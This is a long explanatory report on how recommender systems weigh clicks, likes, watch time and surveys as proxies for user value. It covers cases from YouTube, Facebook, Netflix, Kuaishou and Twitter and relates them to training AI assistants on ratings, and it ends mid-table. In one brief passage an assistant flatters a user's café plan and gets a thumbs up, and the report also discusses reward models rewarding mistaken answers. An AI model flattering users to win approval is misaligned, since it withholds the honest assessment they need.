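# Likes, Engagement and Lasting Satisfaction: What Recommender Systems Learned and What Carries Over to AI Assistants

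## What products record about their users and how it steers them

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees, and in what order. YouTube's home page, the Facebook feed and Instagram's Explore page all run on one. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes an answer instead of picking from existing items, but the companies behind both kinds of product cannot directly observe whether a person got something worthwhile. They can observe what she clicked, how long she stayed, whether she pressed a heart or thumb button and whether she came back the next day, and they use those records to decide what the product does next. Each record is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Recommender teams have spent about two decades working out which proxies to trust, while developers of assistants took up the question much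 more recently.

### The signals

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) sorted platforms' metrics into six kinds. The paper followed a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. The table below uses these six kinds and adds a row for approval signals. All the examples come from one imaginary viewer of a video app.

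| Signal | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | She watches nine minutes of a twelve-minute video about baking bread |
| Approval signal | A voluntary positive or negative mark on an item or answer | She taps the heart under the video |
| Quality score | A score for an item that stays the same whoever is watching | A classifier gives the video's title a low clickbait score |
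| Item-level survey | A question to a sample of users about one item they have just seen | The app asks her what she thought of this video |
| User-level survey | A question about the product as a whole, or about a person's well-being or attitudes | A week later the app asks how satisfied she is with it |
| User control | A setting or button that changes what a user sees later | She blocks a channel |
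| Retention | Whether users come back | She opens the app on 22 days in June |

Cunningham and colleagues don't treat approval as a separate category. They count a like as engagement because it is something a user does to an item and because, unlike a control, it is visible to other people. That is reasonable for a feed, but it groups likes, which express a judgment, with acts that don't. Nine minutes of watching may mean that the video was good, or that the phone was left playing on the kitchen counter. Users of an AI assistant rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and developers can train on those ratings directly, so this report needs a separate term for approval.

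These categories overlap somewhat in practice. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, pressing "Like" on a post shows the user more similar media, which makes the button partly a control. Platforms have also used "see more" and "see less" in both survey questions and controls.

The rows differ in two ways that matter more than the exact borders between them. First, surveys normally go to a random sample, while hearts and comments come from whoever chooses to leave them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, so a thousand hearts and a thousand survey answers are quite different evidence about what users in general think. Second, engagement is recorded for a person and an item together, while retention is recorded only for the person. If our viewer opens the app on 22 days, the logs can't be used to tell which of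 the thousands of items she saw brought her back. A feed has to choose between items, so it needs data about items, and engagement provides an enormous amount of it.

### From signals to an order

Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, has described the machinery in some detail. On Instagram's Explore page, as Meta (2023) lays it out in an engineering post, the system first gathers thousands of candidate posts. A light model cuts these down, and a heavier one then takes the best 100 and estimates, for this particular viewer, the probability of each action she might take on each post. A formula turns the estimates into one number per post. Meta's engineers call the formula a value model, and theirs has this form:

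Total = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) − w₃ × P(see less) + …

P(click) is the predicted probability that the viewer clicks, and w₁ is the weight the company chooses for a click. The other terms work the same way, except that a predicted "see less" counts against the post. The system ranks posts by the total, highest first.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Three posts are candidates for the top of one person's feed. The first set of weights gives a click, a like and a "see less" a weight of 1 each. The second keeps the click at 1 but raises the like to 5 and "see less" to 10.

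| Post | P(click) | P(like) | P(see less) | Total with 1, 1, 1 | Total with 1, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip headline | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle repair video | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the gossip ranks first and the photo last. The other set of weights reverses the whole order, even though the viewer and the predictions are the same. The only difference is how much someone at the company decided a like or a "see less" should count.

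Real formulas have many more terms. In its public description of the Facebook feed, Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models to estimate things like whether a person will comment, how long she will watch, whether she will hide the post and how she would answer a survey about it. Meta also says that no single prediction perfectly measures value. A like is a strong sign of value for some people, but time spent reading may be a better sign for those who never use the button.

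Published weights are easy to misread. In August 2026 the social network X (formerly Twitter) released the working weights of its feed. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this viewer will take the action, not the number of likes or reports the post has collected. X's developers added a note explaining this the next day, after people had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A big weight may only mean that the action is rare. The average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so if the average for a like is p, the like term averages 0.5 × p and the report term averages less than 234 × p/1000, or 0.234 × p, in magnitude, which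 is under half as much.

Such figures also describe only part of a system at one point in time. Platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted about an earlier release. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that X kept back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

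Meta's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020) gives an Instagram formula that multiplies predictions instead of adding them. It takes the probability of a like, raised to the power of one weight, and multiplies it by the probability that the viewer will *not* press "not interested", raised to the power of another. A factor close to zero therefore pulls the whole score down, whereas in a sum a high chance of a click can make up for a near-zero chance of a like.

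Platforms usually make further adjustments after computing a post's total score. Explore may remove or lower potentially harmful posts and avoid showing the same author twice in a row. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. These adjustments are not part of the value model, so anyone who audits a feed by reading only the model's weights will miss them.

### What it means to maximise something

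People often say that a platform "maximises engagement". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a sentence like that could be true:

- **The company goal.** A total that the whole company or a team tries to raise, such as daily active users or revenue, or to lower, such as the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.
- **The team goal, typically over six to twelve months.** The difference between users who received a team's changes and a group that did not.
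- **The launch test, typically one to two weeks.** The differences in clicks, views or quality that inform the decision to release a feature.
- **The ranking formula.** The predicted probabilities, such as that of a click, that the value model adds up each time someone opens the feed.

The same company can have a different goal at each level. Its formula may consist almost entirely of predicted engagement, while its executives care about active users and would give up clicks to get more of them. YouTube, for example, accepted a short-term drop in clicks when it began to reward watch time. Specifying the level resolves a fair number of arguments about platforms' goals.

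Each level also serves as a proxy for the one above it. Engineers pick weights that do well in launch tests, hoping that two good weeks will lead to a good year and that the good year will show up in the company's totals. A short-term measure used to predict a long-term outcome is called a surrogate. Any of these predictions can fail, and a failure at the lower levels may go unnoticed for months because the earliest numbers all look fine.

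The middle two levels rest on experiments. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average, and a difference too large to be random noise must come from the change. If half a million people get new ranking weights for two weeks and click 2% more than half a million who kept the old ones, the new weights caused the extra clicks. A two-week test can't show whether those people will still be using the product next spring. To find out, a company keeps a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without a change for months or years while everyone else has it. Both designs can miss effects on people outside the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long-running feed experiments they reviewed measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who make the posts or on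 the viewers' friends.

### Training an assistant on ratings

An assistant is a language model that builds each answer piece by piece with some randomness, rather than sorting a stock of finished items, so one question can lead to many different answers. To train it on ratings, developers sample two or more answers to the same question and ask a person which is better, or they collect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users leave. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements by giving each answer to a question a single score. For pairs of answers, a common rule sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that people made.

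Developers then train the assistant against the reward model. The assistant generates answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. No human needs to read most of these answers, which makes the method affordable but also risky, because the reward model learned from a limited set of judgements and can be badly wrong about answers unlike any in that set. Developers commonly add a penalty that limits how far the assistant moves from its starting point. The reward model plays roughly the same role as the value model in a feed, except that new weights in a feed only reorder existing posts, while training changes what the assistant writes.

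### What people do, what they mark as good and what they endorse

Suppose a man lies in bed until one in the morning, watches forty minutes of clips of strangers arguing, and likes two of them. On Sunday afternoon a friend asks what he would like from the app, and he says fewer of those clips. The app records what he watched and which clips he liked, but not what he told his friend. That answer was his only statement of his reflective preference, which is what a person says they want from a product after thinking about it.

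Engagement and approval can agree with each other and still both fail to reflect what the user wanted. Suppose a woman shows an assistant her plan for a café and gets warm praise. She presses the thumbs up and returns the next day. If asked beforehand, she would have said she wanted an honest check of the numbers. Her rating and her return visit both look like success, and neither shows that she didn't get that check.

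Platforms have seen this kind of gap in their own data. In a 2018 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more on average with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it.

Surveys can get closer to users' reflective preferences. A question shown two seconds after a clip may capture much the same reaction as a heart would. A user-level survey gives people more room to think, but it covers the product as a whole, so it helps little in choosing between two posts. Even when people consider their answers, they may describe the viewer they would like to be. Still, someone has to ask users what they want on reflection, because click logs don't record it.

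Which of these a company measures matters more because they may diverge once one becomes a target. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring well. Clicks are decent evidence of interest until a formula ranks posts by them. The formula then selects posts that attract more clicks than their content deserves, and publishers learn to write headlines like the gossip item in the table above. The click rate rises but becomes weaker evidence that people were glad they clicked. A reward model can have the same problem, because training searches for answers that score well, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

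## Choosing behavioural signals and setting their weights

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2011, when Cristos Goodrow had just taken over search and recommendations at YouTube, the team was using machine learning to maximise views, which in practice meant clicks. View counts shot up, but the team found that viewers were hopping from video to video instead of finishing long ones. Goodrow's example, in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), is a person who searches for footage of a recent fight. The thumbnail shows a punch, but the video is a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer tries another video and gets more of the same, and the software counts each click as a success.

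Viewers decide to click before they have seen any of the video, so clicks mostly measure the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Uploaders worked this out, and in a 2012 post to its creators, YouTube admitted that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, giving cleavage thumbnails as the example. On a WNYC Studios radio programme about the "reply girls", who had learned to game YouTube's suggestions, Goodrow compared the problem to shopping for a camera, where knowing which one most people buy is less helpful than knowing how much the buyers liked it afterwards. Watch time only partly fits this comparison, because it records how long people watched rather than how much they liked the video.

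On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the main factor in what it recommended. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Business Insider reports that some uploaders phoned to say the site must be broken, including one who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. Most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear, according to Businessworld. YouTube's 2012 post says watch time rose immediately. By May average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, and in 2015 the company said watch time was still growing by 50% a year.

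These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Watch time rose after engineers optimized the software to raise it, which mainly shows that the software worked. YouTube also changed the whole site at once, so the later growth has no comparison group. Visits are a more independent check, and Goodrow said that just as many people came to the site as before. Cunningham and colleagues credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention, citing Goodrow's 2021 post on YouTube's blog. That post reports the 20% drop in views but gives no figure for retention. Watch time was very probably a better signal than clicks, but the size of its effect on retention isn't public.

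YouTube also had a commercial reason to like the new measure, since longer viewing makes room for more advertisements. Creators soon tried to game the measure, some by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share, and others by padding them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither trick would reliably work, because YouTube was optimising for how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next.

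### Predicting seconds with a yes-or-no model

A ranking system has to predict each video's watch time before the viewer chooses one. In 2016, Covington, Adams and Sargin described YouTube's method, which adapts logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. Ordinary logistic regression combines what is known about the viewer and the video into a number x, and e^x is the predicted odds of a click, or the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click.

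The adaptation counts each clicked impression (one showing of a video to one person) once for every second the viewer watched. Each unclicked impression still counts once. Suppose N impressions have the same model inputs, and viewers click on k of them and watch for T₁, T₂, …, T_k seconds.

- Ordinary odds of a click: k / (N − k)
- Odds with the weights: (T₁ + … + T_k) / (N − k)
- Average watch time per impression, with zero for the unclicked ones: (T₁ + … + T_k) / N

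The second line equals the third multiplied by N/(N − k). If p = k/N is the share of impressions that viewers click, that factor is 1/(1 − p). So the learned odds are the expected watch time multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when clicks are rare.

Here is a case with invented numbers, for two videos that YouTube shows 1,000 times each.

| | Misleading thumbnail | Actual match highlights |
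|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 80 | 20 |
| Average seconds watched per click | 15 | 300 |
| Total seconds watched | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 80/920 = 0.087 | 20/980 = 0.020 |
| Weighted odds | 1,200/920 = 1.30 | 6,000/980 = 6.12 |
| True seconds per impression | 1.20 | 6.00 |

A model that predicts clicks scores the misleading video four times as high as the highlights. The weighted model scores the highlights nearly five times as high as the misleading video, and its estimates are only 9% and 2% too high. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains that, when ranking, the system computes e^x and uses the result as an estimate in seconds.

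The shortcut fails when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tests it on 100,000 simulated impressions. With a click probability of 0.1%, the estimate and the true average agree to within about 0.1%. With a probability of 50%, the estimate is 12.6 and the true average is 6.3, which matches the expected factor of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The error is larger for videos with higher click rates, so if two videos have the same expected watch time, the more clickable one ranks higher. This is a mild version of the problem YouTube was trying to fix.

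On apps that play videos full-screen one after another, click labels are unavailable or unreliable, according to *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026). One workaround is to use a rare event, such as watching past a long threshold, as the positive label. The original method, log loss weighted by viewing time, is still commonly used according to *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025), although that paper argues for predicting the time directly.

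### Long videos and long conversations

Watch time also favours long videos, because a viewer can't spend ten minutes on a forty-second clip, however much she enjoys it. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) found that watch time rose with video length in more than 20 billion samples from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Over eleven months in which the platform optimised for watch time, a growing share of its impressions went to longer videos. This shift reinforces itself, because the model is then trained on more examples of long videos and predicts them better. Weighting examples by seconds watched increases the bias, since long videos also get larger weights in training.

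Kuaishou's method sorts videos into groups by length and replaces each watch time with its percentile rank within the group. Suppose someone watches 40 seconds of a 45-second clip and 60 seconds of a ten-minute video. The longer video has the higher watch time in seconds. But 40 seconds might be longer than 80% of the watch times for short clips, while 60 seconds is longer than only 25% of those for long videos, so the model learns to treat the clip as the better match. To rank videos, the system converts each predicted percentile back into seconds using the watch times for that length group. Kuaishou launched the method across its app after it increased viewing in live experiments.

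After the conversion back into seconds, a long video can still outrank a short one that suits the viewer better. Zhan and colleagues intend this. They want to remove the distortion in what the app shows and what the model learns, but keep the effect of people spending longer on longer videos. Their correction improves the estimate of watch time but doesn't address whether watch time should be the goal. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that not all watch time is equal, and described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube went on to survey viewers about their satisfaction.

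Time spent in conversation, the equivalent measure for an assistant, is even harder to interpret. Forty minutes could be an excellent statistics tutorial or six failed attempts to fix the same spreadsheet. A recommender can compare viewing time with the video's length, but nobody knows in advance how long a conversation should take.

### Netflix gives up its stars

Explicit ratings ask people for a judgment after the fact, but that judgment can differ from what they choose to watch. In 2017 Netflix replaced its long-standing five-star scale with a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Todd Yellin, then the company's vice-president of product, told reporters that March that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, and then watch the silly films more often. In Netflix's tests, the thumbs also drew three times as many ratings as the stars.

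Tripling the number of ratings helps a great deal when a system has to learn each person's taste from a handful of them. However, each rating now contains less information, because a thumbs up can mean that a film was acceptable or that it was the best of the decade. The increase is also not evidence that ratings have become more accurate.

Netflix dropped star ratings partly because they predicted viewing badly. A member who gives a documentary five stars and then watches a comedy may be posing as a film critic, or she may be sincerely reporting what she thinks is worth her time. If she is sincere, her rating records something close to a reflective preference, even though it disagrees with her behaviour. Whether dropping the stars was a mistake depends on what Netflix wanted them for. They were a poor guide to what a tired person will play, but possibly a decent one to what she would be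 glad to have watched.

### Facebook's points

Facebook's problem in late 2017 was that people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* drew on leaked internal documents to describe the response, a new measure called "meaningful social interactions" around which the company rebuilt its News Feed ranking. The measure gave each kind of interaction a number of points. CNN Business reported these values for the first half of 2018:

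| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare also counted as significant if it included a photo or video. The company could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger would therefore still earn 9 points.

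In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, publicly explained that Facebook would put more weight on posts that spark conversations so that people would have more chances to interact with those they care about. The points fit that aim, since writing a sentence to a cousin takes more effort than clicking Like and probably means more to both of them. But the five-token minimum cannot distinguish warmth from hostility, so a comment like "You should be ashamed of yourself" meets it even though "Lovely photo!" is too short.

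In the same leaked documents, reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021), company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew the comments and reactions that now carried so much weight. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Staff also blamed the heavy weight on reshares for amplifying angry voices, and noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

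Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes in 2017. A staff member had warned that this could fill feeds with more controversial than agreeable content and let in spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The company's data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxicity (Shorenstein Center, *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*).

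When Facebook introduced the weight, Digital Trends reported the company's reasoning that a reaction is a stronger sign than a like that someone wants to see similar posts. The Cato Institute defended the weight on similar grounds in 2021, arguing that people use the other emoji less often than the like, so choosing one shows more interest. It also pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the change gave a far bigger boost to posts that people loved.

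Cato is right that Facebook never singled out anger for a bonus. But platform-wide totals don't settle much, because a feed ranks individual posts against each other. If a political post gets 100 angry reactions and 10 likes, it earns 510 points, while a neighbour's post with 300 likes earns 300. The number of "love" reactions on wedding photos doesn't affect that comparison. Angry reactions can be common on the posts where they do the most damage, even though they are rare overall.

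The evidence from the leaks also has limits. The finding that misinformation is more common among posts with angry reactions is a correlation, and it doesn't show how much misinformation the five-point weight added to people's feeds. The researchers' finding about publishers is harder to dismiss because it describes people changing what they wrote to score well.

Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 it also stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise posts about politics and civic affairs. Two other platforms at their workshop had also modified their ranking for civic and health content. This is sensible because a comment under a birthday photo and a comment under a post about immigration are different kinds of evidence, and a single global weight counts them equally. Removing one bad signal may also have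 less effect than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Mexican news on Facebook in which articles with more emoji reactions also got more reshares, with the strongest link for "angry". A formula that ignores angry reactions but still counts reshares will therefore keep promoting some of the same articles.

### Which actions predict that people come back

Facebook's points followed a common belief among people who build feeds, that active engagement is worth more for retention than passive engagement. Participants in the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues broadly agreed, meaning that the weights that bring the most people back over the long run would be larger for more active signals. Time spent on an item counts for more than a view, a long comment more than a short one, a repost with text more than a bare repost, and a reaction more than a like. Deliberate acts such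 as bookmarking a post, following its author or registering for an event also rank high.

These practitioners have access to data that outsiders never see, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim. But there is little public evidence. The workshop's paper lists only YouTube's switch to watch time in support of this claim, and the claim is only about retention. Facebook's 2018 weights, which gave five points to a reaction and thirty to a substantial comment, closely matched the workshop's list, and Facebook still ended up with angrier political content. An effortful reply shows that a post mattered to the person replying, but they may have written it because they were furious.

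Even a company that cares only about retention will struggle to find the right weights. The clean method is to run an A/B test for each candidate set of weights, but the effects are so small that each test needs a great many users. Suppose people open an app on 15 days a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and the company wants to detect a change of 0.1%, or 0.015 days. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs 16 × 10² / 0.015² users, which is about seven million. The test also has to run for months. A formula with only ten weights and three possible values for each has 59,049 versions, so companies can test only a small fraction of them.

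The alternative is to search existing logs for actions that correlate with users returning. There is so much data that the estimates are precise, but they are biased. A football fan comments a lot and opens the app a lot on match days, whatever the feed shows him, so a regression on the logs will make it look as if commenting brings him back. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences between users, but Cunningham and colleagues think the bias from unrecorded ones is difficult to remove credibly. They found no consensus on best practice.

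Weights copied from another company therefore deserve little trust. Weights that a company chose by trial and error some years ago also deserve little trust, because the meaning of an action can change. For instance, when Twitter began to play videos automatically, a watched video presumably became weaker evidence that the user had wanted to watch it.

### Inferring value from several actions at once

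Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to avoid hand-picked weights in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), the source of that last example. They borrowed an approach from the social sciences, where researchers often measure something they can't observe, such as political ideology, through several things they can. Here the hidden quantity is V, which is 1 if a user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. The aim is to rank items by the probability that V = 1 given everything she did.

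The method needs an anchor, one action whose relation to V the designer is willing to assume, because many different meanings of "value" would fit the same logs of clicks, replies and reposts. For Twitter's notifications, the three researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They considered the favourite button as a positive anchor but noted that people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

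The inference is easiest to follow in simplified form, again with invented numbers. Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, and the designers assume that users value half of them. Users press "See less often" 20 times, and by assumption all 20 presses fall on the 500 unvalued notifications, so the press rate among those is 4%. Now take any other action. If the button depends only on value, the share of unvalued notifications among those with that action is

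P(V = 0 | action) = P(see less | action) / 4%.

An action that almost never goes with "See less often" must then be a sign of value. But if users press the button on 3 of every 100 notifications they click, the formula gives 3%/4%, so 75% of clicked notifications would be unvalued and a click would count as evidence against value. A press rate above 4% would produce a negative probability of value.

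Something similar happened on the real data. In the simplest model, which treated all actions as independent once V is known, eight of the thirteen estimates were negative. A second model allowed for actions that require other actions first, but most of the estimates were still below the 50% starting point. The researchers then noticed that people often open a notification to find out what it is before they ask to see fewer like it. Once they let the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the person had clicked or opened, the estimates became plausible.

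| Action | P(V = 1), without that link | P(V = 1), with it |
|---|---|---|
| Click, from the notifications tab | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Open, from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watch the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stay longer than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quote with a comment | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model, fitted to three days of notification data covering millions of users, picks up combinations that a plain weighted sum would miss. A lot of active time in the app after opening a notification from the home screen gives a probability of 0.91, but the same activity after a click inside the app gives only 0.64. The lower figure makes sense because the person was already using Twitter, so little of the activity can be attributed to the notification.

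This works under three formal assumptions about the anchor. It must provide some information about value whatever else the user did, and it must not influence the other recorded actions. A press of the button must also indicate the same thing about value whether or not the user clicked first.

The model's weakest input is its estimate of how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the first kind and half of the second. If people click on 6% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, the click rate for valued notifications must be 14%, because half of 14% plus half of 6% is 10%. Of 100 clicks on chosen notifications, 70 are then on valued ones. That figure comes entirely from the comparison and doesn't use the anchor.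 If the algorithm had learned to pick clickable notifications, the method will wrongly count their extra clicks as a sign of value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and call the step a rough heuristic.

They deliberately reported no engagement results, since engagement can't judge a measure meant to differ from it. Instead, they checked whether the estimates fell in a sensible order. That is fairly weak support, because they had added the crucial link after seeing an order that wasn't sensible. They didn't run the better tests they name, such as whether the measure predicts users' survey answers or whether more people complain or leave once a platform ranks by it.

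The choice of anchor also matters more than the probabilities suggest. The paper opens by observing that a user may reply to something because it made her angry, yet in the model a tweet she replies to has a 93% chance of being one she values. For quoting, a common way to mock someone on Twitter, the figure is 100%. People who enjoy being outraged, or who can't look away, don't ask to see less. "Value" in this model therefore means roughly "not the sort of thing people ask to see less of", which is a weaker standard than being glad to have seen it.

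A developer could try the same method on an assistant, with the thumbs down as the anchor, but it would miss the same cases. The woman whose café plan got warm praise had no reason to press thumbs down, so the model would count her follow-up questions and her return the next day as signs of value.

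## Asking users directly and ranking by predicted answers

A platform can find out whether someone valued a video by asking her, but a ranking system needs an answer for every video it might show to every person, and most people answer surveys only occasionally, if at all. Platforms therefore ask about a random sample of views, correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't, and train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. They add this prediction to the value model and run an A/B test to see whether ranking with it helps. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues were already using item-level surveys.

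### YouTube's satisfaction survey

Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, got the idea of measuring satisfaction after watching a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought it was very good and noticed that the company's data didn't record how much he had liked it. In November 2017, Arab News reported that since January YouTube had been promoting videos based partly on predicted satisfaction, using an ongoing survey of nearly 10% of its users to learn to make the predictions. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube also put less emphasis on thumbs up and down, because people press those buttons for different reasons.

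In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow defined "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that the viewer considers valuable. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos with four or five stars count. Suppose a viewer watches 20 minutes of a lecture she rates five stars, 6 minutes of a recipe she rates four, and 30 minutes of a celebrity feud she rates three. Her watch time is 56 minutes and her valued watch time is 26.

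Multiplying predicted watch time by the predicted chance of a high rating can give a badly wrong estimate of valued watch time. Suppose half the viewers of a video stay for ten minutes and give it five stars, while the other half leave at once and give it one. The average watch time is 5 minutes and the chance of a high rating is 50%, so multiplying them gives 2.5 minutes. The true figure is 5, because the people who liked the video did all the watching. The same problem arises with any two actions that tend to go together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* how YouTube now adds outputs to its models to predict certain combinations, such as saving and sharing the same video.

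YouTube still reports valued watch time in its results from live tests. When Zhang and colleagues added these outputs to the notification system, valued watch time rose by 0.19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 0.37%. The system also sent 7.2% fewer notifications, and about 1% fewer people opted out of them. On the homepage, valued watch time rose by 0.05%. Changes this small are detectable only because each arm of such a test typically has tens of millions of users.

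According to YouTube's help page in early 2026, its recommender aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The page lists survey responses among the signals, alongside likes, shares and "not interested" feedback. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, has described the aim as understanding how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", according to Search Engine Journal. Outsiders can't tell from these statements how much the surveys count. PPC Land reports that Beaupré has also said the weights vary between people and devices, with time spent mattering more on a television and likes carrying more information on a phone.

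People can also be satisfied with videos that are false or harmful, as YouTube has acknowledged from the start. Goodrow said in 2017 that he would love it if the satisfaction measure pushed down videos claiming the moon landing was a hoax, but that people report satisfaction with all sorts of things. Approval can also be high because a channel's audience consists largely of people who chose it. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, quote the Stanford researcher Becca Lewis on a political channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. The channel's five latest videos at the time had over thirty times as many likes as dislikes. Bergen and Shaw also note that viewers sometimes coordinate to submit negative survey responses. For news and science, YouTube therefore lets trained human evaluators' judgments override satisfaction.

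### Wording the question

The workshop participants had often found that questions that sound similar get very different answers. Asking people whether they like a post gets different answers from asking whether it is "good for the world", and asking whether it angers them gets different answers from asking whether it would anger others. Someone can consistently say that they like a cruel joke and that it does the world no good.

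Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" and, separately, whether they were "worth your time". In an internal analysis from 2020, users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, good for the world less often than average and bad for the world more often. In a 15-day test the same year, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%, although Facebook had not asked users whether the posts were true.

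But participants in the workshop considered "worth your time" a low bar. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so the answers barely separate a decent post from an excellent one. YouTube addressed this in one survey by offering mostly superlatives, with answers ranging from "not good" and "good" to "absolutely outstanding". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler survey at Kuaishou, which asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". People with no opinion can choose "Uncertain" instead of guessing.

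Platforms can also abuse their freedom to choose the wording. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. The answers can still be true, but an auditor should ask which other questions a company tried and why it dropped them.

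### Choosing which views to ask about

Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge. This rule leaves out most of the videos people abandon at once. If a misleading thumbnail makes most viewers leave after four seconds, the few who stay will supply nearly all the answers, and they will probably be the least annoyed. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, triggered surveys at random, whether the person had watched the video, interacted with it or skipped it. Surveying only the assistant users who reach their tenth message would be a mistake like Kuaishou's, because it would leave out everyone who gave up after the second.

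The timing of the question also affects the answer. Meta's researchers ask right after the video, whereas YouTube's 2017 question was about a video from the past week. A delay lets the first reaction fade, so the answer may be closer to what the person prefers on reflection, but people also forget what they watched.

### Correcting for who answers

Even a random sample of views doesn't produce a random sample of answers. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users, once each.

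| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who answer | 10% | 2% | |
| Answers | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Satisfied answers | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Weight of each answer | 1/0.10 = 10 | 1/0.02 = 50 | |
| Satisfied, after weighting | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |

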